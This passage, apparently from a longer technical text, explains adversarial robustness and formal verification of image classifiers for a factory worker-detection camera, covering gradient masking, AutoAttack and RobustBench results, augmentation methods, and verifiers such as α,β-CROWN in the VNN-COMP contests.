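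The penalty compares two outputs of the model, so it doesn't need a label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) therefore adds unlabelled pictures to the training. A model trained in the ordinary way labels them, and the penalty keeps the new model's outputs steady when the pictures change slightly. A factory camera produces thousands of unlabelled pictures every day, so this extra data would cost the developers little.

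### Why many defences failed under stronger tests

Many other published methods seemed to make models stable but turned out not to. A common reason is gradient masking, where a defence prevents an attack from using the gradient to find harmful input changes, even though those changes still exist.

If developers round the person detector's output to the nearest tenth, a tiny change to the picture usually leaves the output exactly the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no direction to follow and stops at its random starting point, and the tester finds hardly any harmful changes. But a change that moves the unrounded output from 0.9 to 0.2 does the same to the rounded one. The tester can find it by attacking the unrounded model and trying the result on the rounded one, or by keeping the rounding when computing the output but replacing it with a smooth function when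 computing the gradient.

Some reported accuracy scores are too high to be true. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy for changes of up to 0.7 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. No classifier could really do this, because a change of 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn any picture into a uniform grey. The paper's tests used only changes computed in a single step.

To make such errors less likely, researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the nearest point where the answer changes, and one alters random squares of the picture without using gradients. A picture counts as correctly handled only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack can give a much lower score than plain PGD. One network in *Catastrophic Overfitting* scored 51.3% under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

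Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues use AutoAttack to rank published models in *RobustBench*. They exclude defences that have generally zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimisation for each input, unless the defence has a provable guarantee. These features often make attacks harder without making the model more robust. They also invite other researchers to attack the listed models, and record the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

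RobustBench includes several published defences with almost no robust accuracy. One, from a leading machine learning conference in 2020, has a clean accuracy of 93.8% and a robust accuracy of 0.3%. More recent cases are less extreme. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for three additions to models that already had adversarial training.

| Addition | Original model | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, strongest known attack |
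|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 model of Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 model | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

MeanSparse removes small deviations from the average inside the network, somewhat like the rounding in the example. Testers lowered its scores with a smoother gradient, and they lowered the score in the third case by transferring harmful pictures from the original model. In all three cases the model appeared to improve under AutoAttack, but after the stronger attack it scored lower than it had without the addition.

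AutoAttack therefore gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a later attack can lower that limit again. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites criticism that AutoAttack alters pictures so much that a detector can easily notice the changes, and that its results depend on image resolution. Easy detection matters to anyone who can check incoming pictures for tampering, but it doesn't make the classifier itself more stable.

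### Where results stand

These are the highest scores in copies of RobustBench from April and May 2026, with the older methods for comparison. Robust accuracy is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or a stronger test. CIFAR-100 has small pictures like CIFAR-10's but 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Data and largest change | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
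|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| | Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| | Bartoldson and colleagues, the highest listed | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | Highest listed | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | Ordinary training | 76.52 | 0.00 |
| | Highest listed | 78.62 | 59.68 |

Training can make a model more stable. A model trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues is 44.0% accurate under AutoAttack, close to the 45.8% they reported in 2017. But the best CIFAR-10 model still fails on about a quarter of the pictures after changes that people barely notice, and the best ImageNet model fails on about two fifths after changes half as large.

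Larger changes reduce accuracy much more. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained with PGD has a robust accuracy of 47% at 8 levels, 33% at 12, 22% at 16 and 11% at 32, which is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten categories.

Much of the improvement since 2017 came from larger networks and more training pictures, which generative models now supply. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic pictures. They also measured how the loss $L$ depends on the number of parameters $N$, the number of training pictures $D$ and the quality of those pictures. Their formula amounts to

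$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+q)^{c}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+q)^{d}$$

where $q$ is zero if the synthetic pictures have the same statistics as real ones and grows as they become less realistic. They estimated the other letters from their training runs. With more parameters and more pictures, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but the last one remains. Even with perfect synthetic pictures ($q = 0$), the loss can't fall below $E$, which they convert to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

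Matching human performance by scale alone would be impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about $10^{30}$ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available at the time. Their best model took a little over $10^{21}$ calculations.

They then showed people the pictures that had fooled the model. In this small study, people also reached only about 90%, because the attack had changed some pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. For example, a horse might no longer look like a horse. A model scores a point for keeping its original answer on these pictures, although a person would say the answer should change. This makes models' scores hard to interpret as they approach 90%.

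In April 2026, two years after publication, this model still headed the CIFAR-10 list. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. This may be because researchers stopped submitting models, not because progress stopped, but recent papers don't report a clear advance on the record. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests an addition to adversarial training on a medium-sized network. The network's lowest score across several attacks is 50.6%, with a clean accuracy of 86.7%. That is better than the older methods in the paper's comparison but far from the record.

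*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) instead looks for inputs that are distributed differently from clean ones. It reports 94.2% clean and 67.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best RobustBench entry with the same network has 92.2% and 67.7%. The new method looks slightly better overall, but its developers designed their own attack against it. Given the cases in the table above, its robust accuracy needs an independent test.

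### Must stability cost accuracy?

Adversarial training has lowered clean accuracy in nearly every comparison. Bunzel compared the models on RobustBench with ordinary models. When the network designs were identical, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. In the factory, a loss of this size could mean that the system misses more workers on ordinary days but fewer on days when the picture is slightly off.

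Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, and proved it for an artificial task. In one version of the task, each case belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong input equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also 10,000 weak inputs, each equal to 0.03 times the class plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

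A single weak input barely helps predict the class, but the sum of all of them has an average of 300 for class +1 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every input by up to 0.06 can move the average of each weak input for class +1 from 0.03 to −0.03, and then the sign of the sum is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong input is either 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this input is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

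A better classifier can't avoid this conflict. To be 99% accurate, a classifier must be right in most of the cases where the strong input is wrong, so it must usually follow the weak inputs when the two disagree. An attacker can create the same disagreement in any example. As a result, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data wouldn't raise this limit, because the limit comes from the task.

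In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues replied that real pictures aren't like this. They measured the distances between pictures with different labels in common data sets and found them well above twice the usual $\varepsilon$. Suppose that every picture with a person differs from every picture without one by more than $2\varepsilon$ in at least one colour value. Then a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest of these pictures labels them all correctly, and changing their colour values by up to $\varepsilon$ doesn't alter its answers. Since a classifier can therefore be both accurate and stable, Yang and colleagues attributed the loss of accuracy to the training methods.

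This reply shows that the conflict is avoidable for those pictures, but not how developers can find a classifier that avoids it. The nearest-neighbour rule needs all the pictures, including ones not yet taken, and performs poorly with only the training pictures. The separation also holds only between real pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people assign some altered pictures to a different category from the real one, even when the two are within 8 levels of each other. On these altered pictures, a perfectly stable classifier disagrees with human judgement.

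The results since then fit Yang and colleagues' view better. Additional data has improved clean and robust accuracy together, from 87% and 44% for Mądry and colleagues' model to 94% and 74% for the highest listed model. An unavoidable conflict like the one in the artificial task would limit how far both can rise together. The best robust model is now only 1.1 points less accurate on clean pictures than RobustBench's ordinary model, although the ordinary model is smaller and was trained without synthetic pictures. The gap is larger in Bunzel's comparison, where the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model he lists reaches 99.5%.

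Developers can also combine two models. MixedNUTS, an ensemble of a robust and an ordinary network, has a clean accuracy of 95.2% and a robust accuracy of 69.7% on RobustBench. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of the ordinary model on the list, but its robust accuracy is four points below the leader's. For a manufacturer, the current size of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy matters more than the dispute over principle. The trade-off is small when models sort tiny images into ten categories, but still considerable on harder tasks.

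### Training for blur, fog and moved cameras

Most input changes in a factory hall are not caused by an attacker, so developers can also train on random changes, which is called data augmentation. The simplest version adds blur, noise or a slight rotation to the training pictures and keeps their labels. It assumes that changes in use will resemble those made in training, and that the changes made in training don't alter the correct answer. The second assumption fails when a crop removes the worker from a picture labeled as containing one, and the model then learns to report people who aren't there.

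AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes the changes more varied. It sends a picture through several short chains of simple operations, such as rotating it or reducing the number of colours, and blends the results with the original in random proportions. It leaves out operations that closely match the corruptions in the ImageNet-C test, so a good score can't come from training on those corruptions. The assumption is that a model trained on many such mixtures will also cope with corruptions it hasn't seen, such as fog or motion blur.

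AugMix also adds a consistency loss, a penalty for differences between the outputs for an input and its altered copies. For one altered copy $\tilde{x}$, a consistency loss has the general form

$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda\, d\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $d$ measures the difference between the outputs and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. TRADES has the same structure, but it searches for the most harmful copy, while AugMix draws its copies at random. Developers use consistency losses for language models too. The penalty assumes that the answer should be the same for both inputs. It is zero when the model misses the crouching worker in both, so only the first term can correct that error.

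These methods work well on tests of natural corruptions. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, RobustBench lists an accuracy of 73.5% for a network with ordinary training and 88.8% for a smaller network trained with AugMix, which is also slightly more accurate on clean pictures. On ImageNet-C, AugMix raised accuracy from 39.5% to 49.3% with the same network design. Unlike adversarial training, it didn't reduce accuracy on clean pictures.

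Much simpler training provides a good part of the gain. A network trained on a mix of ordinary and noisy pictures reached 85.0% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, although its clean accuracy was 93.2%. In a separate pair of models, which differ slightly in design, the one with the consistency loss scored about one point higher. Most of AugMix's benefit on this test therefore seems to come from the varied pictures.

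For robots, developers can vary the whole scene by using randomised simulation. Before each practice run, the simulator draws the position of the lamps, the camera angle, the colour of the table, the weight of the part and the delay in the motors from ranges that the developers have set. If $\xi$ stands for all these settings and $p$ for their distribution, training minimises the average

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[\,\text{loss of } f_\theta \text{ in scene } \xi\,\big]$$

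The hope is that the real hall will look to the robot like one more random scene. The method covers changes that have a large effect on the pixels, such as moving the camera, and it varies many factors together. It assumes that the real settings lie within the chosen ranges and that the simulator models their effects correctly.

Training on a wider range of conditions prepares the robot for more halls but can make it perform worse in each one. If training varies the floor's grip from that of dry concrete to that of oil, and the robot can't detect which surface it is on, the movement with the lowest average loss may be too slow for the dry floor where it works.

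The benefit on familiar kinds of change can be large, as ZimaBlue's gain under camera changes showed.

### From one kind of change to another

A model can be very stable under the changes it was trained on and still do worse than an ordinary model under other changes. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model was right 74.4% of the time, while the three models with adversarial training were right 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% of the time.

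Researchers explain the result for fog by the scale of the patterns that a model uses. Adversarial training makes a model rely less on fine detail and more on broad differences in brightness, which fog weakens because it mainly reduces contrast over large areas of the picture. This fits the logistic formula, where training removes weight from inputs that differ only faintly between classes. If fog also makes the remaining differences faint, the model has little information left to tell the classes apart.

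Fog is an unfavourable example for adversarial training, which does help on average across the corruptions in the CIFAR-10 test. One large network trained against changes of up to 8 levels per value reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training. Limiting Euclidean distance instead raised this to 88.2%. Both adversarially trained networks were much larger than the AugMix network but did no better on this test.

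The average benefit didn't carry over to ImageNet-C in the one case RobustBench lists. A network with adversarial training scored 36.1%, while an ordinary network of similar design scored 39.5%. The adversarially trained network lost fewer points to the corruptions, but it scored eight points lower on uncorrupted images.

Training on ordinary or randomly altered pictures gives little protection against worst-case changes. *Beyond Accuracy* found that AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. Random noise almost never matches a worst-case change, so a model can train on millions of noisy pictures without learning to resist one.

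Even among worst-case changes, resistance to one kind doesn't ensure resistance to another. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a tool for testing robustness, recommends testing with changes limited by several measures of size, because a test with only one measure can miss a model's worst failures. Resistance can also fail when changes are larger than those used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that limit.

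Combining methods helps to some extent. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, a network trained with AugMix's varied pictures but without its consistency loss scored 86.6%. Adding a form of adversarial training that limits how different the altered pictures look, rather than how much their colour levels change, raised this to 88.5%. The test covers 15 types of corruption that researchers have used for years. ImageNet-C uses the same types, and Croce and colleagues warn that models may by now have adapted to it. They therefore added a newer test for ImageNet models that accounts for the scene's three-dimensional shape, so that distant objects disappear into fog before near ones.

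The factory's developers still have to decide which changes to train for. Adversarial training against changes of up to 8 levels per value doesn't cover the nudged camera, which changes thousands of values by about 100 levels each. Training on randomly shifted pictures easily covers it, but the developers have to anticipate that the camera mount could come loose.

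## Can stability under small changes be proved?

Robust accuracy measured with attacks can fall when someone invents a stronger attack. For some networks and some small changes, engineers can instead prove that no permitted change alters the answer, which rules out every later attack of that kind.

### What a certificate adds to a test

Nobody can test every permitted version of a picture. If each of the factory camera's 921,600 colour values may rise or fall by up to 2 levels, a single picture has $5^{921{,}600}$ versions, a number with about 644,000 digits.

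Sampling can be badly misleading even when a network has few inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between verifiers, programs that try to prove properties of neural networks. One task used small networks with 30 inputs that sort sentences for chatbots. For 1,080 regions, each built around the rewordings of a sentence, the verifiers had to determine whether the network gives the right answer everywhere in the region. SobolBox, an entrant that samples points and searches further around the most suspicious ones, reported 816 regions as safe. The winning verifier proved only 433 safe and found a counterexample in each of the other 647.

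A certificate guarantees that a particular network's output has a specified property for every input in a permitted set. A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and for which a certificate exists. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 test pictures right with certificates, and attacks fail on 70. Its true robust accuracy then lies between 60% and 70%, and better proofs can raise the lower figure.

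### Interval bounds on a small network

Suppose a tiny network decides whether to stop the robot arm from the brightness of two patches in the picture, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its inner units use the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, which equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2 + 0.1$$

The arm stops when $y$ is above zero. For a picture with $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, the output is 0.5 and the arm stops. The developers want to prove that it still stops if each brightness changes by up to 0.1. The simplest method carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

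| Quantity | Original picture | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| $h_1$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| $y$ | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The lower bound on $y$ is negative, so these intervals don't prove that the arm stops, but they don't prove that it fails to stop either. The bound of −0.1 combines $h_1 = 0$ with $h_2 = 0.2$. No picture produces both, because $h_1$ is 0 only when both patches have a brightness of 0.5, and $h_2$ is 0.2 only when $x_1 = 0.7$ and $x_2 = 0.5$. Interval arithmetic treats each unit separately, so in a deep network the bounds tend to loosen from layer to layer until they are useless.

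Interval bounds are still popular because they take little more computation than running the network, and developers can also use them in training. Adversarial training with projected gradient descent searches for a harmful input change, but the loss it finds may underestimate the worst possible loss. Interval bounds give an upper limit on that loss, so a network trained to keep the limit low is easier to certify afterwards.

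### Linear bounds and splitting into cases

A tighter method keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Since $x_1$ is never below 0.5 and $x_2$ never above it, $h_1$ always equals $x_1 - x_2$. The other unit bends, because $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ can have either sign. A verifier can replace the bend with a straight line that is never below it. For a ReLU whose input ranges from $l$ to $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, that line is

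$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

Here $l = -0.2$ and $u = 0.2$, so $h_2 \le 0.5\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 0.1$. Putting this into the formula for $y$ gives

$$y \ge 2(x_1 - x_2) - 0.5\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.5\,x_1 - 2.5\,x_2 + 0.5$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $x_1 = x_2 = 0.5$, where it is 0. This linear relaxation improves the bound from −0.1 to 0, but the proof still narrowly fails because the arm stops only if $y$ is above zero. The shortfall comes from the gap between the line and the bend, which reaches its maximum of 0.1 where $x_1 + x_2 = 1$.

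The verifier can close the gap by splitting the problem at the bend. If $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, then $h_2 = 0$ and

$$y = 2(x_1 - x_2) + 0.1 \ge 0.1$$

If $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, then $h_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and

$$y = 2(x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 0.1 = x_1 - 3x_2 + 1.1 \ge 0.1$$

Every permitted picture belongs to one of these cases, so $y$ is at least 0.1 and the arm always stops.

In branch and bound, the verifier first computes a bound. If the bound doesn't prove stability, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases and computes a new bound for each. It drops each case it proves stable and keeps splitting the rest until no cases remain, it finds a real counterexample or it runs out of time.

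The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with linear bounds and handles many cases at once on a graphics processor. It tightens the bounds by adjusting two sets of numbers, α and β. The α values are the slopes of the straight lines below the ReLUs, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The β values add the condition of each split, such as $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, to the bound.

In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues present a recent addition that cuts away the parts of the input region that a linear bound has already settled. In the small network, the linear bound is above zero everywhere except at the corner $x_1 = x_2 = 0.5$, so only that point would remain to be checked. According to the developers' entry in the 2025 contest, clipping more than halved problem size and running time for one kind of control network.

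### Why exact proofs can take so long

Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases a verifier may have to check, so a network with 300 of them could have $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Good bounds let the verifier settle most cases without checking them individually, but no known method avoids this growth for every network.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has a permitted input that breaks a given property. A computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. But in the worst case, every known method for finding a counterexample or ruling one out takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

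The reason is that a ReLU network can represent a logic puzzle. Let each input be 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$$

is 1 if at least one of $a$, $b$ and $c$ is true, and 0 if all are false. Replacing $a$ with $1 - a$ gives "not $a$". With many such units, and a few more that reject inputs between 0 and 1, a network can test whether an assignment satisfies a whole list of conditions. A verifier that could quickly analyse every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, and computer scientists have looked for a fast general method for decades without success.

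One set of tasks in the 2025 contest consisted of 100 such puzzles with up to 100 variables. Kaulen and colleagues report that three verifiers solved all of them, so some moderately large problems can be solved despite worst-case hardness. But because of that hardness, developers can't know in advance whether a proof for their network will take a second or a year.

### Certificates from noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the inside of the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed how to obtain exact certificates this way in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system adds random noise to the picture many times, classifies each noisy copy and gives the most common answer. The noise on each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a noisy copy receives the winning label with probability $p$, the majority answer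 stays the same for every change whose Euclidean distance is below

$$r = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. For $\sigma = 0.5$, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.326 \approx 1.16$.

The formula comes from the worst possible classifier. Among all classifiers that give the winning label with probability $p$, a change does the most damage to one with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. This boundary lies at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the picture. A change of length $s$ towards the boundary reduces the probability of the winning label to

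$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - s/\sigma\big)$$

which is above one half as long as $s$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the example, at least 91% of the noisy copies keep their label after a change of length 0.5. No other classifier with the same $p$ does worse, so the certificate holds for a network of any size or design.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the developers have to estimate it from samples, with the same reasoning as for failure-free miles. If all $n$ noisy copies receive the same label, then with 99.9% confidence

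$$p \ge 0.001^{1/n}$$

Showing that $p$ is at least 0.99 therefore takes 688 copies that are all classified the same way. A camera that takes ten pictures a second would need 6,880 classifications a second. More copies bring little further benefit. With 100,000 such copies the radius is 1.91, and with a million it is 2.17.

The certificate is also statistical. At 99.9% confidence, about one certificate in 1,000 could be false, or ten among 10,000 certified pictures. A developer can reduce this risk by raising the confidence to 99.99%, which takes only a third more copies.

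A larger $\sigma$ gives a larger radius only if the network still recognises the noisy picture. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the typical noise on each colour value is half the range from black to white. Developers train the network on noisy pictures, but training cannot restore details that the noise has destroyed, such as a grey glove against a grey panel.

The method works much less well when the limit applies to each colour value separately. Changing $d$ values by $\varepsilon$ each gives a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, so the radius guarantees stability only up to

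$$\varepsilon = \frac{r}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and a radius of 1.16 covers a change of about 5 levels in every value. For the factory camera, the same radius covers only 0.3 levels per value, which is less than the smallest change a value can have. Covering 2 levels per value would require a radius of 7.5. With $p = 0.99$, that radius requires noise with a standard deviation more than three times the range from black to white.

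### Networks that cannot change quickly

Designers can also build a network with a known Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. Dividing an output's distance from the threshold by $L$ then gives a certified radius.

The small network shows how to find $L$. If the inputs change by $a$ and $b$, the two sums $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ change by $a - b$ and $a + b$, and

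$$(a-b)^2 + (a+b)^2 = 2\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

The first layer therefore stretches every change by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. A ReLU never increases a difference. The last layer has weights 2 and −1, so it stretches a change by at most $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{5}$. So the whole network has $L \le \sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{5} \approx 3.16$.

Permitted pictures are at most $0.1\sqrt{2} \approx 0.141$ from the original, so $y$ can fall by at most 0.447, from 0.5 to about 0.053. This proves that the arm stops, without any splitting. It works because both layers can reach their maximum stretch for the same change. The layers of deeper networks usually can't, so multiplying their factors exaggerates the slope. For example, ten layers that can each double a change give a bound of 1,024, even if no actual change grows nearly that much.

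Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks therefore restrict each layer during training so that it can't enlarge a change in its input, for example by using weights that only rotate the input. The whole network then has $L \le 1$. A single run of the network gives both the answer and the certificate, without sampling or search. For a classifier with several labels, the certified radius is the difference between the two highest scores divided by $\sqrt{2}$.

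The restriction makes training harder, because the network can't amplify a faint difference to tell a worker from a panel. As with smoothing, a limit on Euclidean distance allows very little change per colour value when the change is spread over the whole picture. If the factory software's score is 0.3 above the threshold and $L = 1$, the certificate covers a change of only 0.08 levels in every colour value. A white jacket changes the picture by a Euclidean distance of 102 on the 0 to 1 scale, so a slowly changing score could in theory separate many pictures by wide margins, but training has to find such a score.

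### What verifiers can prove today

The verification contest, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run every verifier on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 verifiers competed on 3,618 tasks with 553 networks. α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. Vibecheck came second. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A deliberately simple verifier that computes linear bounds but never splits them came ninth.

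The results for α,β-CROWN in 2025 give an idea of the range. "Refuted" means that it found a permitted input that breaks the property.

| Task | Parameters | Permitted change | Proven | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentences | 4,000 | Region around rewordings | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Objects in a room | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Camera moves by about 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | 94 | 5 | 1 |
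| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 1 level per colour value | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to the picture | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 1 to 15 levels per colour value | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | One pixel to all pixels | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network doesn't determine how hard a proof is. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 tasks for VGG-16, a large image classifier, partly because some of them allow changes to only a few pixels. It left 75 of 200 tasks undecided for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain multiplications and other operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, and each task had a limit of 100 seconds.

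These shares aren't certified accuracies. The CIFAR-100 task excludes pictures that a simple method could already certify, and the transformer tests also exclude pictures on which an attack had succeeded. An ordinary test set would include more pictures that are easy to certify and more with easy counterexamples.

Developers must also accept weaker networks if they want proofs of this kind. The two transformers, with two and three layers, classify 60% and 62% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, whereas the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5%. The traffic sign networks were worse at resisting changes. Nine of the 45 tasks allowed a change of just one level per colour value. Since α,β-CROWN left only two tasks undecided, it must have found a harmful change in at least seven of the nine.

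The camera movements most resemble a real disturbance in the factory, but they are tiny. The smallest camera rotation in Fei and colleagues' robot tests was 2°, about 8,000 times the 0.00025° in this task. A worker who brushed against the camera mount would move it far outside the certified range.

### Can the verifiers be trusted?

A verifier is a program, so it can have faults. To test for them, the α,β-CROWN team designed a task in which every network had a hidden counterexample, so any reported proof had to be false. In the 2025 contest, NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA 18, out of 50. α,β-CROWN reported none, but it had an advantage because its own developers designed the task. The contest also can't catch an error that no competitor contradicts. Kaulen and colleagues want verifiers eventually to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

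Rounding makes it harder to decide which verdicts are right. A proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of every operation, and the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine and not on another. They therefore published two sets of results, one with a tolerance of one millionth and one with no tolerance. Of SobolBox's 816 "safe" verdicts on sentences, 403 counted as wrong with the tolerance and 21 without it.

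The choice also changed the ranking of NNV, a verifier that can use a statistical method on large networks, which came first on CIFAR-100 without the tolerance but scored zero with it. NNV declared 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 tasks safe, but α,β-CROWN had counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 verdicts conflicted.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to lie exactly inside the permitted set. If the output breaks the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the verifier keeps its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another verifier's proof. They acknowledge that results very close to the boundary can still depend on the machine. In the factory, engineers can reduce this problem by requiring a proof that $y$ stays above 0.01 rather than just above zero.

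### Aircraft networks and an international standard

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its 45 experimental neural networks have become the standard example in this field. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs that describe the two aircraft, such as their speeds and the distance between them. Its five outputs are scores for possible advice, and the network gives the advice with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. One requires that a network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards it.

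Checking four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each gives 186 tasks. In the original work, some tasks took days and some never finished. In 2025, three verifiers settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per task. They proved the property in 139 tasks and refuted it in 47, revealing situations in which the networks don't behave as specified.

These proofs cover more than small changes around test examples. The inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can specify whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds and require the right advice throughout them. Nobody can describe "every picture with a worker in it" as ranges of 921,600 colour values, so proofs for the factory camera have to start from individual pictures.

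Engineers can now run these checks in commercial engineering software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how, but an example in a manual does not amount to approval by an aviation authority.

The aerospace company Collins needs methods that certification authorities will accept, so it gave the contest networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last. Six verifiers settled all 62 tasks, proving 39 and finding counterexamples to 23. Some tasks required the estimate to stay stable when up to 16 inputs change by as much as 40%. Others required it to move in the right direction when a measurement changes. If the estimate must actually move, a network that always gives the same answer would fail these tasks.

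ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) sets out how to use such proofs. Engineers describe the network as a mathematical function, state the requirement mathematically and apply a method that yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A stability criterion must define at least the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the expected property. Engineers who compare two networks must use the same task, inputs and objective for both.

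These rules exclude vague claims such as "the network is 95% robust". For the factory, a suitable criterion would be that for each of 2,000 listed pictures of workers, no change of up to 2 levels per colour value moves the output below the stopping threshold. An inspector could repeat that check. But ISO/IEC also warn that such guarantees don't extend to other samples, so passing the check would not prove that the output is stable for pictures outside the list.

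### Correct proofs about the wrong thing

A proof of stability holds only for the inputs and changes it lists. Pictures of the white jacket and of the worker crouching behind the panel can both fall outside every region covered by a proof, and those regions make up a tiny fraction of all possible pictures.

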